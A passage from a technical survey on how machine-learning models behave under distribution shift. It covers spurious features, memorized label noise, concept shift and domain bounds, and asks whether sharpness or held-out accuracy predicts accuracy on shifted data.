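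$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tfrac12\varepsilon-\tfrac12\alpha\eta)^2\big]=\frac{1+v}{4}.$$

This error is 0.5 in-distribution, half that of the simpler model. On shifted data it passes 1 when $v$ exceeds 3, and at $v=7$ it is 2. The best regression for the shifted data would have an error of 0.875, so the other 1.125 comes from weights that no longer fit. If the noise disappeared instead, the error would fall to 0.25. The theorem's condition depends on the size of the change in either direction, but in this example only extra noise increases the error.

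Here the ranking can reverse when the spurious feature merely becomes less reliable, even though it never points the wrong way. Similarly, a background that was right 70% of the time was enough to reverse the ranking of the animal classifiers. The theorem proves that reversals are possible but not how common they are, which Teney and colleagues studied in experiments on real datasets. They also suggest, informally, that the pattern depends on the size of the shift. After a mild shift, most features still work and in-distribution accuracy still predicts accuracy on the shifted data well. Larger shifts make more features spurious, which can weaken or reverse the relationship between the two accuracies. After an extreme shift, hardly anything a model has learned is useful.

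Ordinary tuning can make a model rely on a spurious feature. Ridge regression adds a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights to the training loss, and practitioners usually choose the $\lambda$ that gives the lowest held-out error. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) finds that this $\lambda$ falls in a range where the model relies on the spurious feature and where a larger $\lambda$ increases that reliance. The reliance helps in-distribution because the spurious feature carries information about the core feature and so about the label. If the two features become independent after the shift, a lower bound on the error rises with the model's reliance on the spurious one. This doesn't prove that the error itself rises with every increase in reliance, but it limits how well a heavily reliant model can do.

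### Memorized label noise

Features that never predicted the label can also reverse a ranking. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) call these nuisance features in *Accuracy on the wrong line*. They become a problem when some training labels are wrong, because a model that fits every training example must fit the wrong labels too. The core features predict the correct labels, so the model fits the wrong ones by putting weight on nuisance features that happen to distinguish the mislabelled examples. These weights may do little harm on new in-distribution data, because the nuisance features vary around zero and their contributions tend to cancel. A shift that moves many of these features at once can make the contributions add up.

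Sanyal and colleagues prove this for a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and answers "positive" if the total score is above zero. The shift adds a random amount to each nuisance feature, independently of the others, and leaves the core features alone. Their theorem has three conditions:

- The model uses $m$ nuisance features, and the size of each one's weight lies between $a$ and $b$.
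- The shift works against the model. Averaged over the nuisance features in proportion to their weights, it pushes the score down by at least $g$ per unit of weight.
- The highest score of any input, $C$, is no greater than $m\,a\,g$, the least that the whole push can amount to on average.

The probability that the shift turns a positive answer into a negative one is then at least

$$1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{(m\,a\,g-C)^2}{2\,m\,b^2\sigma^2}\right),$$

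where $\sigma$ measures how much each feature's shift varies around its mean. The total push grows in proportion to $m$, while the random variation partly cancels and grows only with $\sqrt m$. For example, let every nuisance weight be 0.1, with $g=\sigma=0.25$ and $C=1$. With 40 nuisance features the formula guarantees nothing. With 50 the probability is at least 63%, and with 100 the answer is practically certain to change.

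Requiring every score to be small is unrealistic, so a corollary covers the case where only some inputs have small scores. The guaranteed damage is then proportional to the share of inputs with small scores. The corollary also allows the shift to be a mixture, with one part working against positive answers and the other against negative ones.

Label noise is not part of the theorem itself. To connect the two, Sanyal and colleagues study the smallest set of weights that fits a noisy training set exactly, and show that under certain conditions on the noise, at least one nuisance weight must be large. But the theorem requires a lower limit on the smallest nuisance weight in use, not the largest, so the claim that label noise produces the kind of model the theorem covers is based partly on simulations.

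In those simulations, the data had one core feature and 299 nuisance features, and 20% of the training labels were wrong. As the training set grew, accuracy rose on in-distribution data but fell on shifted data. With clean labels, accuracy rose on both. A larger training set with the same rate of wrong labels contains more of them to memorize, and the models used more nuisance features and gave them larger weights.

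Sanyal and colleagues built the shift separately for each model, moving every nuisance feature by 0.25 on average in the direction that opposed that model's own weight. This is closer to an attack than to a change of hospital, where all the candidate models would face the same new patients. When they varied the direction, in-distribution and shifted accuracy were inversely related only while the shift lay within about 45 degrees of direct opposition to the weights. In 299 dimensions, a random direction is nearly always within a few degrees of perpendicular to the weights. A reversal of this kind therefore seems to need either a shift related to what the models memorized or a much larger shift.

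The image experiments are better evidence because all the models were tested on the same shifted data. One experiment used satellite photographs of five kinds of site. In 90% of the training images, the kind of site and the region of the world followed a fixed pairing, and the researchers corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5. The shifted data were photographs taken later. The researchers trained more than 400 networks of five architectures. Among networks that fitted all the noisy labels, those with higher in-distribution accuracy had lower accuracy on the shifted data. The relationship was positive with clean labels, and positive but weaker among networks trained on noisy labels that did not fit all of them, for instance because training stopped early.

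A second experiment used coloured handwritten digits, with colour as the spurious feature, and networks 16 to 2,048 units wide. The correlation was positive when label noise was low and negative when it was high. In both experiments, the reversal required both the spurious feature and the noise. This is consistent with the theorem of Teney and colleagues, in which a spurious feature is enough by itself if it changes enough, because the change in these datasets may be too small. The results suggest that a team that knows its labels are unreliable should be wary when ranking models that have fitted all of them.

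### When more training data hurts

Training on more data is the most dependable way to improve a model in-distribution. Dziugaite and colleagues found that most measures worked well when only the size of the training set changed. In *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift*, Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2024) worked out when even the comparison between smaller and larger training sets reverses. They study ridge regression in which the inputs keep their distribution but the true coefficients change from $\beta$ to $\tilde\beta$. The length of $\tilde\beta$ divided by the length of $\beta$ is $\kappa$, and the angle between them is $\theta$.

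With no training data, ridge regression predicts zero for every input. With unlimited data it learns $\beta$ exactly. The squared errors on shifted data, leaving aside noise in the new labels, are

$$E_0=\kappa^2\|\beta\|^2,\qquad E_\infty=(1-2\kappa\cos\theta+\kappa^2)\|\beta\|^2.$$

So unlimited training data gives a lower shifted error than no data only if $\kappa\cos\theta>\tfrac12$. Nguyen and colleagues show that when there are very many features of equal variance and the penalty is tuned to minimize in-distribution error, the shifted error moves steadily from $E_0$ to $E_\infty$ as the training set grows. Below the threshold, every additional example therefore lowers the in-distribution error and raises the shifted error.

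The quantity $\kappa\cos\theta$ measures how much of the old rule remains in the new one. If the coefficient vector keeps its length but changes direction, more training data raises the error on shifted data once the vector has turned by more than 60 degrees. If some coefficients stay the same and the rest drop to zero, more training data raises the error once the unchanged coefficients account for less than half of $\|\beta\|^2$. Label noise affects how fast the error changes with more data but doesn't change either threshold.

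When features differ in variance, adding training data can help at some stages and hurt at others. A regression learns the high-variance features first. If the shift affects those features, error on shifted data can rise before it falls. If the shift affects the low-variance features, error falls before it rises, so a model trained on a moderate amount of data can beat models trained on less or more.

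Nguyen and colleagues tested the theory on small transformers (the type of network behind language models) that had learned to do regression from examples in their input. The transformers' errors closely matched the formulas, including the change from helpful to harmful examples. They also trained simple classifiers on images of handwritten digits and of clothing, then shuffled the low-variance features between test images so that those features no longer carried information about the label. When few features remained intact, classifiers trained on more images were less accurate. This shift was artificial, but it was the same for every model, unlike the one Sanyal and colleagues simulated.

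### What the training data leave out

A well-known bound separates what a team can know before deployment from what it cannot. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider binary classification with a source distribution $S$, which supplies the training data, and a target distribution $T$, which corresponds to the shifted data. For every model $h$ in a class $\mathcal H$,

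$$\epsilon_T(h)\le\epsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12 d(S,T)+\lambda^*.$$

Here $\epsilon_S$ and $\epsilon_T$ are the error rates on the source and target distributions. The divergence $\tfrac12 d(S,T)$ is the largest difference, over all pairs of models in the class, between how often the two models disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs. The joint error $\lambda^*$ is the lowest $\epsilon_S+\epsilon_T$ that any single model in the class achieves.

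The proof compares $h$ with the model $h^*$ that achieves this lowest total. On the target, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on the target exceeds the rate on the source by at most the divergence. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound.

A team can estimate only the first term from held-out source data. The divergence doesn't depend on labels, so the team can estimate it from unlabelled target inputs, such as the Guangzhou scans in the earlier example. Ben-David and colleagues estimate a closely related divergence by training a classifier to distinguish source inputs from target inputs. The joint error, $\lambda^*$, depends on target labels. If the labelling rule changes but the input distribution does not, the divergence is zero and the whole effect of the shift is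 in $\lambda^*$, so the team cannot detect it from the training data or unlabelled target data.

Ranking models by the bound always gives the same order as ranking them by source error, because the other two terms are the same for every model in the class. But the bound is only an upper limit, and the true target errors can fall in the opposite order, so the bound doesn't justify choosing the model with the lowest source error. In the animal example with $s=0.3$, suppose the class contains only the pure shape model and the pure background model, and the two features' errors are independent. The models then disagree on 26% of source photographs and 62% of target photographs, so the divergence term is 0.36. The joint error is 0.4, achieved by the shape model.

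| Model | Source error | Bound on target error | True target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| Background | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.70 |

Both bounds hold, and the background model has the lower one. When the hidden terms are this large compared with the differences in source error, the bound can't show which model is better. It can do so when those terms are close to zero, because a model's target error then can't be much higher than its source error.

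### Shifts that help, and rankings that hold

A shift does not have to do damage. If the background became right 95% of the time, every classifier that used it would improve and the order would stay the same. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*, derived a formula for the average effect. Kernel regression predicts an output from an input's similarity to the training examples, and very wide neural networks behave like it under some conditions. When the labels have no noise, the expected squared error is

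$$E_{\text{shift}}=E_{\text{in}}+v^\top \mathcal O' v,$$

where the vector $v$ depends on the task, the similarity function and the training data. The matrix $\mathcal O'$ records how the new distribution of inputs differs from the old one, as seen through the patterns that the regression can learn. It is zero when there is no shift. Its eigenvalues can be positive or negative, and so can the added term.

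Canatar and colleagues took 1,000 images of handwritten eights and nines and kept the training distribution fixed. They then adjusted how often each image appeared in the test, once to minimize the predicted error and once to maximize it. Images common in one test were rare in the other. The first test gave a lower error than a test that matched the training distribution, and the second gave a higher error. Networks with 2,000 units per layer followed the predictions closely. The derivation of these predictions uses the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, and it applies only to networks that behave like kernel regression.

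The ranking of two models can reverse even when both make fewer errors on the new data. Suppose that model A misclassifies 10% of easy images and 30% of hard ones, while model B misclassifies 15% of easy images and 20% of hard ones. On an equal mixture, B is better, with 17.5% errors against 20%. On easy images alone, both improve, but A is better. Changing the mixture of inputs is enough to reverse the ranking, without any spurious feature or change in the labelling rule.

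LeJeune, Liu and Heckel (2022), in *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization*, looked for conditions that rule out such reversals. In one case, the training inputs vary in every direction that the true rule uses. If the variance is equal in those directions and data are plentiful, ridge regression learns the true coefficients multiplied by $1/(1+\lambda)$. Its squared error on any input distribution is a constant times $(1-1/(1+\lambda))^2$, plus noise. Only the constant and the noise depend on the distribution, so tuning $\lambda$ on in-distribution data cannot favour a model that does worse on shifted data.

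They extend this to classifiers with a ridge penalty in the limit of very many features, when the inputs are Gaussian and centred on zero both before and after the shift. Models that differ in penalty strength, amount of training data, training loss or even label noise all lie on one rising curve of shifted error against in-distribution error. Label noise does no special harm here, unlike in Sanyal and colleagues' result. The noise still causes random errors in the weights, but the shift changes only how much the inputs vary and in which directions, and does not systematically move them in a direction that makes those errors more harmful.

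The guarantee depends on what the team measures. It covers shifts that emphasize the features the model learned well or badly when the team measures error rates, but not when it measures squared error. For the logistic loss, a standard training loss for classifiers, LeJeune and colleagues give a counterexample in which the relationship is not monotonic even though the one between error rates is. They therefore recommend validating classifiers by error rate instead of loss. They also tracked deep networks during training on one set of handwritten digits and tested them on a harder set. The curve, fitted separately to each architecture, described most of the networks well but not ResNet-50. Accuracy on the harder digits tended to dip partway through training, which they attribute to changes in the networks' features, which their theory assumes are fixed.

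Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove that a model that depends on few features generalizes to new data if the old and new distributions overlap enough on the features that matter and on those the model uses, however much they differ on everything else. The theorem gives little assurance about a model that has memorized label noise through a hundred nuisance features, because the distributions would have to overlap on all hundred. Sparsity alone is not enough. A classifier that uses only the background is as sparse as one that uses only the animal's shape. If each animal always had its own background in training but the backgrounds are later swapped, the new combinations of shape and background never occurred in the training data, so the required overlap is missing.

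## Why do flat minima sometimes go with worse results on shifted data?

In several experiments, flatter networks did worse on shifted data than sharper ones. Many researchers had expected flat minima to help there too, since sharpness had been among the best predictors of generalization in the first large in-distribution test. The leading explanation is that sharpness partly reflects the learning rate, and a large learning rate helps some kinds of training but harms others.

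### Why flatness should help

The usual argument, which *ZENITH* (2026) sets out, treats new data as a small displacement of the loss surface. Training and test examples from the same distribution give surfaces of nearly the same shape, with minima in slightly different places. If the minimum moves by $\Delta$, the loss at the trained weights rises by about

$$\tfrac12\Delta^\top H\Delta\le\tfrac12\lambda_{\max}\|\Delta\|^2,$$

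where $H$ is the Hessian and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the curvature in the sharpest direction. A displacement of 0.1 costs at most 0.005 if $\lambda_{\max}=1$, but up to 0.5 if $\lambda_{\max}=100$.

An older argument favors flat minima because they make a model simpler to describe. The weights can be rounded coarsely without raising the loss much, so writing them down takes fewer digits. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) traces this idea to Hinton and Zemel and to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, who added that the minimum should be equally flat for every weight. Early experiments seemed to support this argument. *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Keskar and colleagues drew wide attention to the subject by finding that large training batches tended to increase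 both sharpness and test error.

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed Rényi sharpness, use an identity that also bears on shifts. A layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. If the input changes to $x+\rho Ax$ for some matrix $A$, then

$$W(x+\rho Ax)=(W+\rho WA)x,$$

so the network reacts as if its weights had changed and its input had not. Making every pixel value 10% larger, for example, has the same effect as making the first layer's weights 10% larger. A network that tolerates changes to its weights should tolerate this kind of shift.

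Both arguments require the change to be small. If a spurious feature's correlation with the label reverses, the loss surface on the shifted data may have an entirely different shape, and the flatness of the original surface doesn't limit the loss on the shifted data.

### The rescaling objection

Dinh and colleagues (2017) showed that a network's sharpness can change greatly while its outputs stay the same. *Hide & Seek* (Da Silva, Dangel and Oore, 2025) illustrates this with a two-weight network that computes $\theta_2\theta_1x$. Dividing $\theta_1$ by any nonzero number and multiplying $\theta_2$ by the same number leaves every output unchanged. If the loss is $(\theta_1\theta_2-1)^2$, the largest curvature at a minimum is $2(\theta_1^2+\theta_2^2)$, which is 4 when both weights are 1 and about 200 when they are 10 and 0.1. Larger networks allow the same rescaling between neighbouring layers.

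Adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues proposed in 2021, answers the objection by measuring each disturbance relative to the weight it affects:

$$S_\rho(w)=\max_{|\delta_i|\le\rho|w_i|}L(w+\delta)-L(w).$$

To see why this works, suppose that multiplying the weights by positive factors $c_i$ never changes the network's outputs, so that $L(w\odot c)=L(w)$, where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Any disturbance allowed at the rescaled weights has the form $\delta'\odot c$, where $\delta'$ is a disturbance allowed at the original weights. Then

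$$L(w\odot c+\delta'\odot c)=L\big((w+\delta')\odot c\big)=L(w+\delta').$$

Both maxima are therefore over the same set of losses, so they are equal. In the two-weight example with $\rho=0.1$, the worst disturbance enlarges both weights by 10%, and adaptive sharpness is $(1.1^2-1)^2=0.044$ for both versions of the network.

Adaptive sharpness still depends on the scale of the network's output scores. Once a classifier gets every training example right, scaling up its scores drives both the loss and the adaptive sharpness towards zero without changing any predictions. One remedy is logit normalization, which divides each example's scores by their standard deviation before computing the loss.

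### A test on modern networks

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested whether adaptive sharpness predicts error in the kinds of networks people were then using. They studied four collections:

- 56 vision transformers that learned from scratch on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The training runs differed in data augmentation (random changes to the training images), weight decay and dropout, and test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%.
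- 72 versions of CLIP, an image model pretrained on far more data than ImageNet contains. One was the original model, and the others had further training on ImageNet with randomly chosen settings. Such further training of a pretrained model is called fine-tuning.
- 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Only the random seed differed.
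- 200 ResNets and 200 small vision transformers that learned from scratch on CIFAR-10. Andriushchenko and colleagues kept only those with at most 1% training error.

The shifted data were ImageNet-R (artworks and other renditions), ImageNet-Sketch (drawings), ImageNet-A (photographs that are hard for classifiers), three parts of HANS (sentence pairs that test for reliance on superficial reading rules) and corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The table gives the Kendall correlation between worst-case adaptive sharpness and error for each dataset at one disturbance size. A positive value means flatter models tended to make fewer errors.

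| Models | Logit normalization | In-distribution | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet transformers | yes | 0.08 | R 0.09, Sketch 0.09, A −0.07 |
| ImageNet transformers | no | −0.42 | R −0.27, Sketch −0.27, A −0.41 |
| CLIP | yes | 0.04 | R −0.39, Sketch −0.28, A −0.41 |
| CLIP | no | 0.20 | R −0.51, Sketch −0.18, A −0.58 |
| BERT | yes | 0.04 | HANS −0.09, −0.14, −0.21 |
| BERT | no | 0.04 | HANS −0.24, −0.22, −0.07 |
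| CIFAR-10 ResNets | yes | 0.30 | corrupted 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNets | no | −0.36 | corrupted −0.42 |
| CIFAR-10 transformers | yes | −0.20 | corrupted −0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 transformers | no | −0.68 | corrupted −0.63 |

CLIP is the clearest case of a shift changing the relationship between sharpness and error. If the two were unrelated, their correlation among 72 independent models would usually lie within about 0.16 of zero. By that standard, sharpness was almost uninformative about error on ImageNet, but the flatter models were clearly worse on the shifted data. The shift therefore made a nearly uninformative measure misleading rather than reversing a good one. In the CIFAR-10 collections, the correlations were much the same on the original and shifted data, so where flatter networks did worse under shift, they also did worse in-distribution.

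The CLIP result largely holds across different definitions of sharpness. Andriushchenko and colleagues calculated twelve versions, covering average-case and worst-case sharpness, with and without normalization, at three perturbation sizes. On the three shifted sets and a fourth, ObjectNet, 44 of the 48 correlations were negative.

One version, normalized average-case sharpness, did work for the transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet. Its correlation with error was 0.42 to 0.46 on ImageNet and 0.29 to 0.43 on the four shifted sets. But for 54 similar transformers pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, its correlation with error on ImageNet was between −0.11 and −0.25. A team choosing among the pretrained models could not have relied on the measure's success with the first group.

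Andriushchenko and colleagues also checked whether the very flattest models performed well, which would make a weak overall correlation matter less to such a team. They did not find this consistently in any of the four collections.

### How the learning rate could cause this

Near a minimum with curvature $\lambda$, the gradient is $\lambda$ times the distance from the minimum. A training step with learning rate $\eta$ therefore multiplies that distance by $1-\eta\lambda$, and the distance shrinks only if $\lambda<2/\eta$. Plain gradient descent can settle only where the curvature is below 20 if the learning rate is 0.1, or below 200 if it is 0.01. Large learning rates thus tend to lead to flatter minima. Earlier work had established this link for ordinary sharpness, and Andriushchenko and colleagues also found it for adaptive sharpness, in the CIFAR-10 networks and the CLIP models.

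When a network learns from scratch, a large learning rate often improves generalization, partly because it makes training noisier. In this setting, flatter networks tend to generalize better.

Fine-tuning starts from weights that already encode useful features. CLIP's features work well on drawings and unusual photographs because they were learned from a much larger dataset than ImageNet. A large learning rate moves the weights further from their starting point and can erase these features. The network may still learn everything it needs for ImageNet, so its error there need not rise, but it loses features that would have helped on the shifted data. In this case, the flatter models, which were trained with large learning rates, do worse on that data.

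Sharpness varies with the learning rate in both cases, but raising the learning rate helps in one and hurts in the other. Similarly, the support vector machine's norm was informative only because of how training had set it.

In the CLIP collection, larger learning rates went with both lower sharpness and higher error on the shifted data. But other settings varied at the same time, and Andriushchenko and colleagues offer the explanation as a hypothesis. A more direct test would compare models that share a learning rate. The BERT copies do, and worst-case sharpness correlated only weakly with their error, which is consistent with the hypothesis. However, the correlation for one average-case version of sharpness reached −0.58 on a part of HANS, which differences in learning rate cannot explain. The hypothesis also doesn't easily account for the CIFAR-10 transformers, which were trained from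 scratch and still made fewer errors when they were sharper.

### Two kinds of flatness that disagree

Different definitions of sharpness measure different things, which is part of the difficulty. Andriushchenko and colleagues analyze this in a diagonal linear network, which makes the same predictions as linear regression but stores each coefficient as a product of two weights, $\beta_i=u_iv_i$. They assume that the training features are uncorrelated and equally scaled, so changing the coefficients by $\Delta\beta$ from a perfect fit raises the squared loss by $\sum_i(\Delta\beta_i)^2$.

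If someone disturbs the weights slightly, $\Delta\beta_i\approx v_i\,\delta u_i+u_i\,\delta v_i$. To stop the result from depending on how each coefficient is split between its two weights, let

$$\delta u_i=\sqrt{|u_i|/|v_i|}\;\epsilon_i,\qquad \delta v_i=\sqrt{|v_i|/|u_i|}\;\epsilon_i'.$$

Substituting these gives $(\Delta\beta_i)^2\approx|\beta_i|(\epsilon_i\pm\epsilon_i')^2$, where the sign depends on the signs of the weights. For independent random disturbances with variance $\rho^2$, the average rise in loss is

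$$2\rho^2\sum_i|\beta_i|.$$

The worst disturbance of total length $\rho$ acts only on the largest coefficient, and raises the loss by

$$2\rho^2\max_i|\beta_i|.$$

Average-case sharpness is thus proportional to the sum of the absolute coefficients, and worst-case sharpness to the largest one. Suppose two networks fit the training data equally well, one with coefficients 4, 0, 0 and 0 and the other with 2, 2, 2 and 2. The first is flatter on average because its coefficients sum to 4 rather than 8, but the second is flatter in the worst case because its largest coefficient is 2 rather than 4. The average-case measure is the better guide when only a few features truly matter, and the worst-case measure is better when all of them matter about equally.

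The assumption about the features can't be exactly true when there are fewer training examples than features, which is when many different perfect fits exist. Even so, the average-case formula was a good approximation in 200 networks that Andriushchenko and colleagues trained on a problem where 90% of the true coefficients were zero. In these networks, average-case adaptive sharpness had a correlation of about 0.8 with test loss, and it could rank them in the opposite order from worst-case sharpness. A team would need to know something about the true rule to pick the right definition of sharpness, and that is hard to know for photographs or text.

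### Evidence in favour of flatness

Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness*, prove a bound for shifted data in which flatness helps. They divide the space of possible examples into $K$ cells. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest difference in loss between a training example and any other example in its cell, and let $d$ add up the differences between the shares of training and shifted examples in each cell. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected loss on shifted data is at most

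$$\hat L_S+M d+2\epsilon+3M\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln2+2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\hat L_S$ is the training loss, $M$ is the largest possible loss and $n$ is the number of training examples. A small shift may move examples only within their cells, which leaves $d$ unchanged. Zou and colleagues then show that $\epsilon$ has an upper limit that rises with sharpness. Their main proof covers networks with one hidden layer in which only the output weights learn, under further conditions on the loss.

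This bound, like Ben-David and colleagues', is only an upper limit, so it cannot show which of two models is better. If a spurious feature reverses, many examples also move to different cells, and flatness does not reduce $Md$.

Zou and colleagues support the theory with two experiments. In the first, they fitted ridge regressions to 50 examples and then rotated the true coefficients. Stronger penalties gave flatter solutions and lower error on the shifted data. But stronger penalties also shrink the coefficients, which by itself lowers the error on the shifted data. For example, if the old and new coefficient vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, a model that learned the old vector exactly has a squared error of 2, while a model with coefficients half that size has a squared error of 1.25. Zou and colleagues' sharpness measure includes the squared length of the coefficients, so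 shrinking them tends to reduce measured sharpness too.

The second experiment compares separately trained networks on the same shifted data, which is closer to the problem of choosing a model. Zou and colleagues trained small networks on handwritten digits rotated by five angles and tested them on a sixth. They used four training methods with six seeds each, and flatter networks were generally more accurate. However, they rescaled sharpness to make the methods comparable, and the four test angles they pooled all lay between angles the networks had seen. The shift was therefore mild, which is when the bound is most favourable to flatness.

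Other researchers train for flatness directly. Stochastic weight averaging saves the model's weights at intervals late in training and averages them. In *SWAD* (2021), Cha and colleagues save the weights more often before averaging. They report better results than with ordinary training when the model is tested on data sources absent from the training set, and they attribute the improvement to flatter minima.

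At each training step, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, calculates the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. *Towards Understanding the Role of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Schapiro and Zhao, 2024) compared the original SAM and seven variants with the standard optimizer Adam on four distribution shifts.

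| Shift | Adam | SAM | Best variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits rotated by 60 degrees | 25.3% | 26.1% | 27.2% |
| Digits with a constant added to every pixel | 85.0% | 93.9% | 96.5% |
| Forest records from places farther from water | 69.8% | 72.3% | 73.6% |
| School portraits from later years | 86.4% | 87.8% | 90.8% |

SAM's average gain is 3.4 percentage points, but only 1.6 points without the second dataset. The shift in that dataset adds a constant to every pixel, which has almost the same effect as changing the constant terms in the network's first layer. Because this shift resembles a change in the weights, flatness may help more there than elsewhere. Schapiro and Zhao also used a learning rate of 0.01 with SAM and 0.001 with Adam, so some of the difference may come from the learning rate. The last column is optimistic too, because it reports whichever variant did best on the shifted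 data.

Researchers have since adapted SAM to training data from several sources. Flattening only the total loss can leave the losses on individual sources with opposite slopes. For example, if the losses on two sources are $1+w$ and $1-w$, their sum is flat although each one changes with $w$. *DGSAM* (2025) aims to reduce the sharpness of each source's loss individually.

### Does a helpful training method make a useful measure?

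Suppose SAM lowers one network's sharpness from 10 to 8 and its error from 20% to 18%, and lowers another's sharpness from 4 to 3 and its error from 30% to 27%. Among the four models (each network trained with and without SAM), the flatter model has the lower error in only two of the six pairs, for a Kendall correlation of −0.33. Choosing the flattest model would give 27% error when one with 18% was available. SAM's gain is measured by comparing two ways of training the same network, but choosing a model means comparing networks that differ in many other ways.

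The gain from weight averaging may not come from flatness. *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) reports that SAM gives minima about as flat as weight averaging does but lower accuracy on shifted data. Combining the two makes the minima even flatter, yet Yu and colleagues report that adding SAM to SWAD can reduce accuracy. If flatness were the main cause of the gain, the combination should have done best.

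*Diverse Weight Averaging* offers another explanation, that averaging cancels some of the random differences between models, which matter more when the new inputs are unlike the training inputs. Averaging can't remove a mistake that all the models share, such as reliance on the same spurious feature, and the method does not help when the link between that feature and the label changes.

SAM does not always produce flatter minima, either. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained networks with and without SAM, augmentation and weight decay, using the same ten starting points and data orders for each method. The table gives average results for a ResNet on CIFAR-10. The Fisher–Rao norm is a sharpness measure calculated from the weights and gradients, and it does not change when layers are rescaled against each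 other.

| Training | Training accuracy | Clean test accuracy | Corrupted test accuracy | Fisher–Rao norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100% | 72.0% | 58.6% | 0.03 |
| SAM | 100% | 79.4% | 66.3% | 0.11 |
| Augmentation | 99.0% | 88.6% | 68.8% | 3.94 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 97.7% | 90.8% | 71.4% | 5.57 |

The flattest network here performed worst on both clean and corrupted images, so the data shift did not cause the failure of ranking networks by sharpness. Results were less uniform on harder images, and on TinyImageNet SAM alone made the minima slightly flatter.

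Mason-Williams and colleagues argue that sharpness reflects how complex the network's learned function is. They trained small networks to separate two rings of points. Sharpness rose as they moved the rings closer together, even though every network classified all the test points correctly.

For the image classifiers, confidence probably explains part of the pattern. The usual loss has almost no slope or curvature once a network is very confident and right about every training example, so an overconfident network looks flat. The plain networks had an expected calibration error of 0.186, compared with 0.014 for those trained with augmentation and SAM. The networks trained with augmentation and SAM also fitted the original training images less completely, so some of the difference in sharpness may just reflect how closely each network fitted those images.

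*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) uses theory to reach the opposite conclusion, that augmentation flattens minima and tightens a bound on the error for shifted data. Its theorem applies when the augmented images fill a region around each original. Random crops and rotations change an image in only a few ways, so the networks in the table may not meet this condition.

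The relationship also depends on which networks one compares. Mason-Williams and colleagues found that flatter networks had smaller generalization gaps among plain networks, but found no such pattern among networks trained with augmentation and SAM. In the CIFAR-10 ResNets that Andriushchenko and colleagues studied, sharpness correlated strongly with error among networks with the same augmentation settings, but did not correctly rank networks with different settings by error. Sharpness may therefore be more useful for comparing runs of one training recipe than for choosing between recipes, although it can mislead even within one recipe when fine-tuning runs use different learning rates.

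### Newer work on transformers

Adaptive sharpness may have failed on transformers because it corrects for too few of the weight changes that leave their outputs the same. A transformer's attention mechanism, which sets how strongly each part of the input influences the others, uses two weight matrices only through the product $W_QW_K^\top$. Replacing $W_Q$ by $W_QA$ and $W_K$ by $W_K(A^{-1})^\top$ leaves this product the same for any invertible matrix $A$. Adaptive sharpness scales each disturbance to the size of a single weight, which does not correct for this replacement because $A$ can mix weights together.

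Da Silva and colleagues define geodesic sharpness to remove this ambiguity. It treats all equivalent settings of the weights as one point and measures disturbances along curved paths between these points. They report that it correlates more strongly with generalization than earlier sharpness measures do in large vision transformers and language models. But they define generalization as the difference between training and test performance, so the stronger correlation does not show how geodesic sharpness relates to performance on shifted data. If the learning rate caused the CLIP result, a more exact measure of flatness could even make the reversal clearer.

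*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) bounds the error of an idealized learner that minimizes training loss, weight norm and sharpness together. The proof constructs one flat transformer that computes the desired function, and the bound depends on that transformer's sharpness and norm. The bound can help predict which functions such a learner will generalize on, but it can't be used to rank two trained transformers.

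## When is held-out accuracy a safe guide to accuracy on shifted data?

Held-out accuracy has predicted accuracy on shifted data better than sharpness has. In most large comparisons, models with higher held-out accuracy also tend to be more accurate on shifted data. But held-out accuracy is little help in choosing between models that score nearly the same, and it can favour the wrong model when the candidates differ mainly in how much they rely on spurious features.

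### A line across thousands of models

In the best-known study, *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers, random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers, and plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its in-distribution accuracy. They converted each accuracy $A$ to the probit scale, $\Phi^{-1}(A)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2, so the scale stretches differences near 100%.

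On this scale, the models often lay close to a straight line. The table's last column gives the share of variation in shifted accuracy that the line explained.

| Training data | Shifted data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a new collection made in the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes from another source | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Test images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
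| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a new collection made in the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
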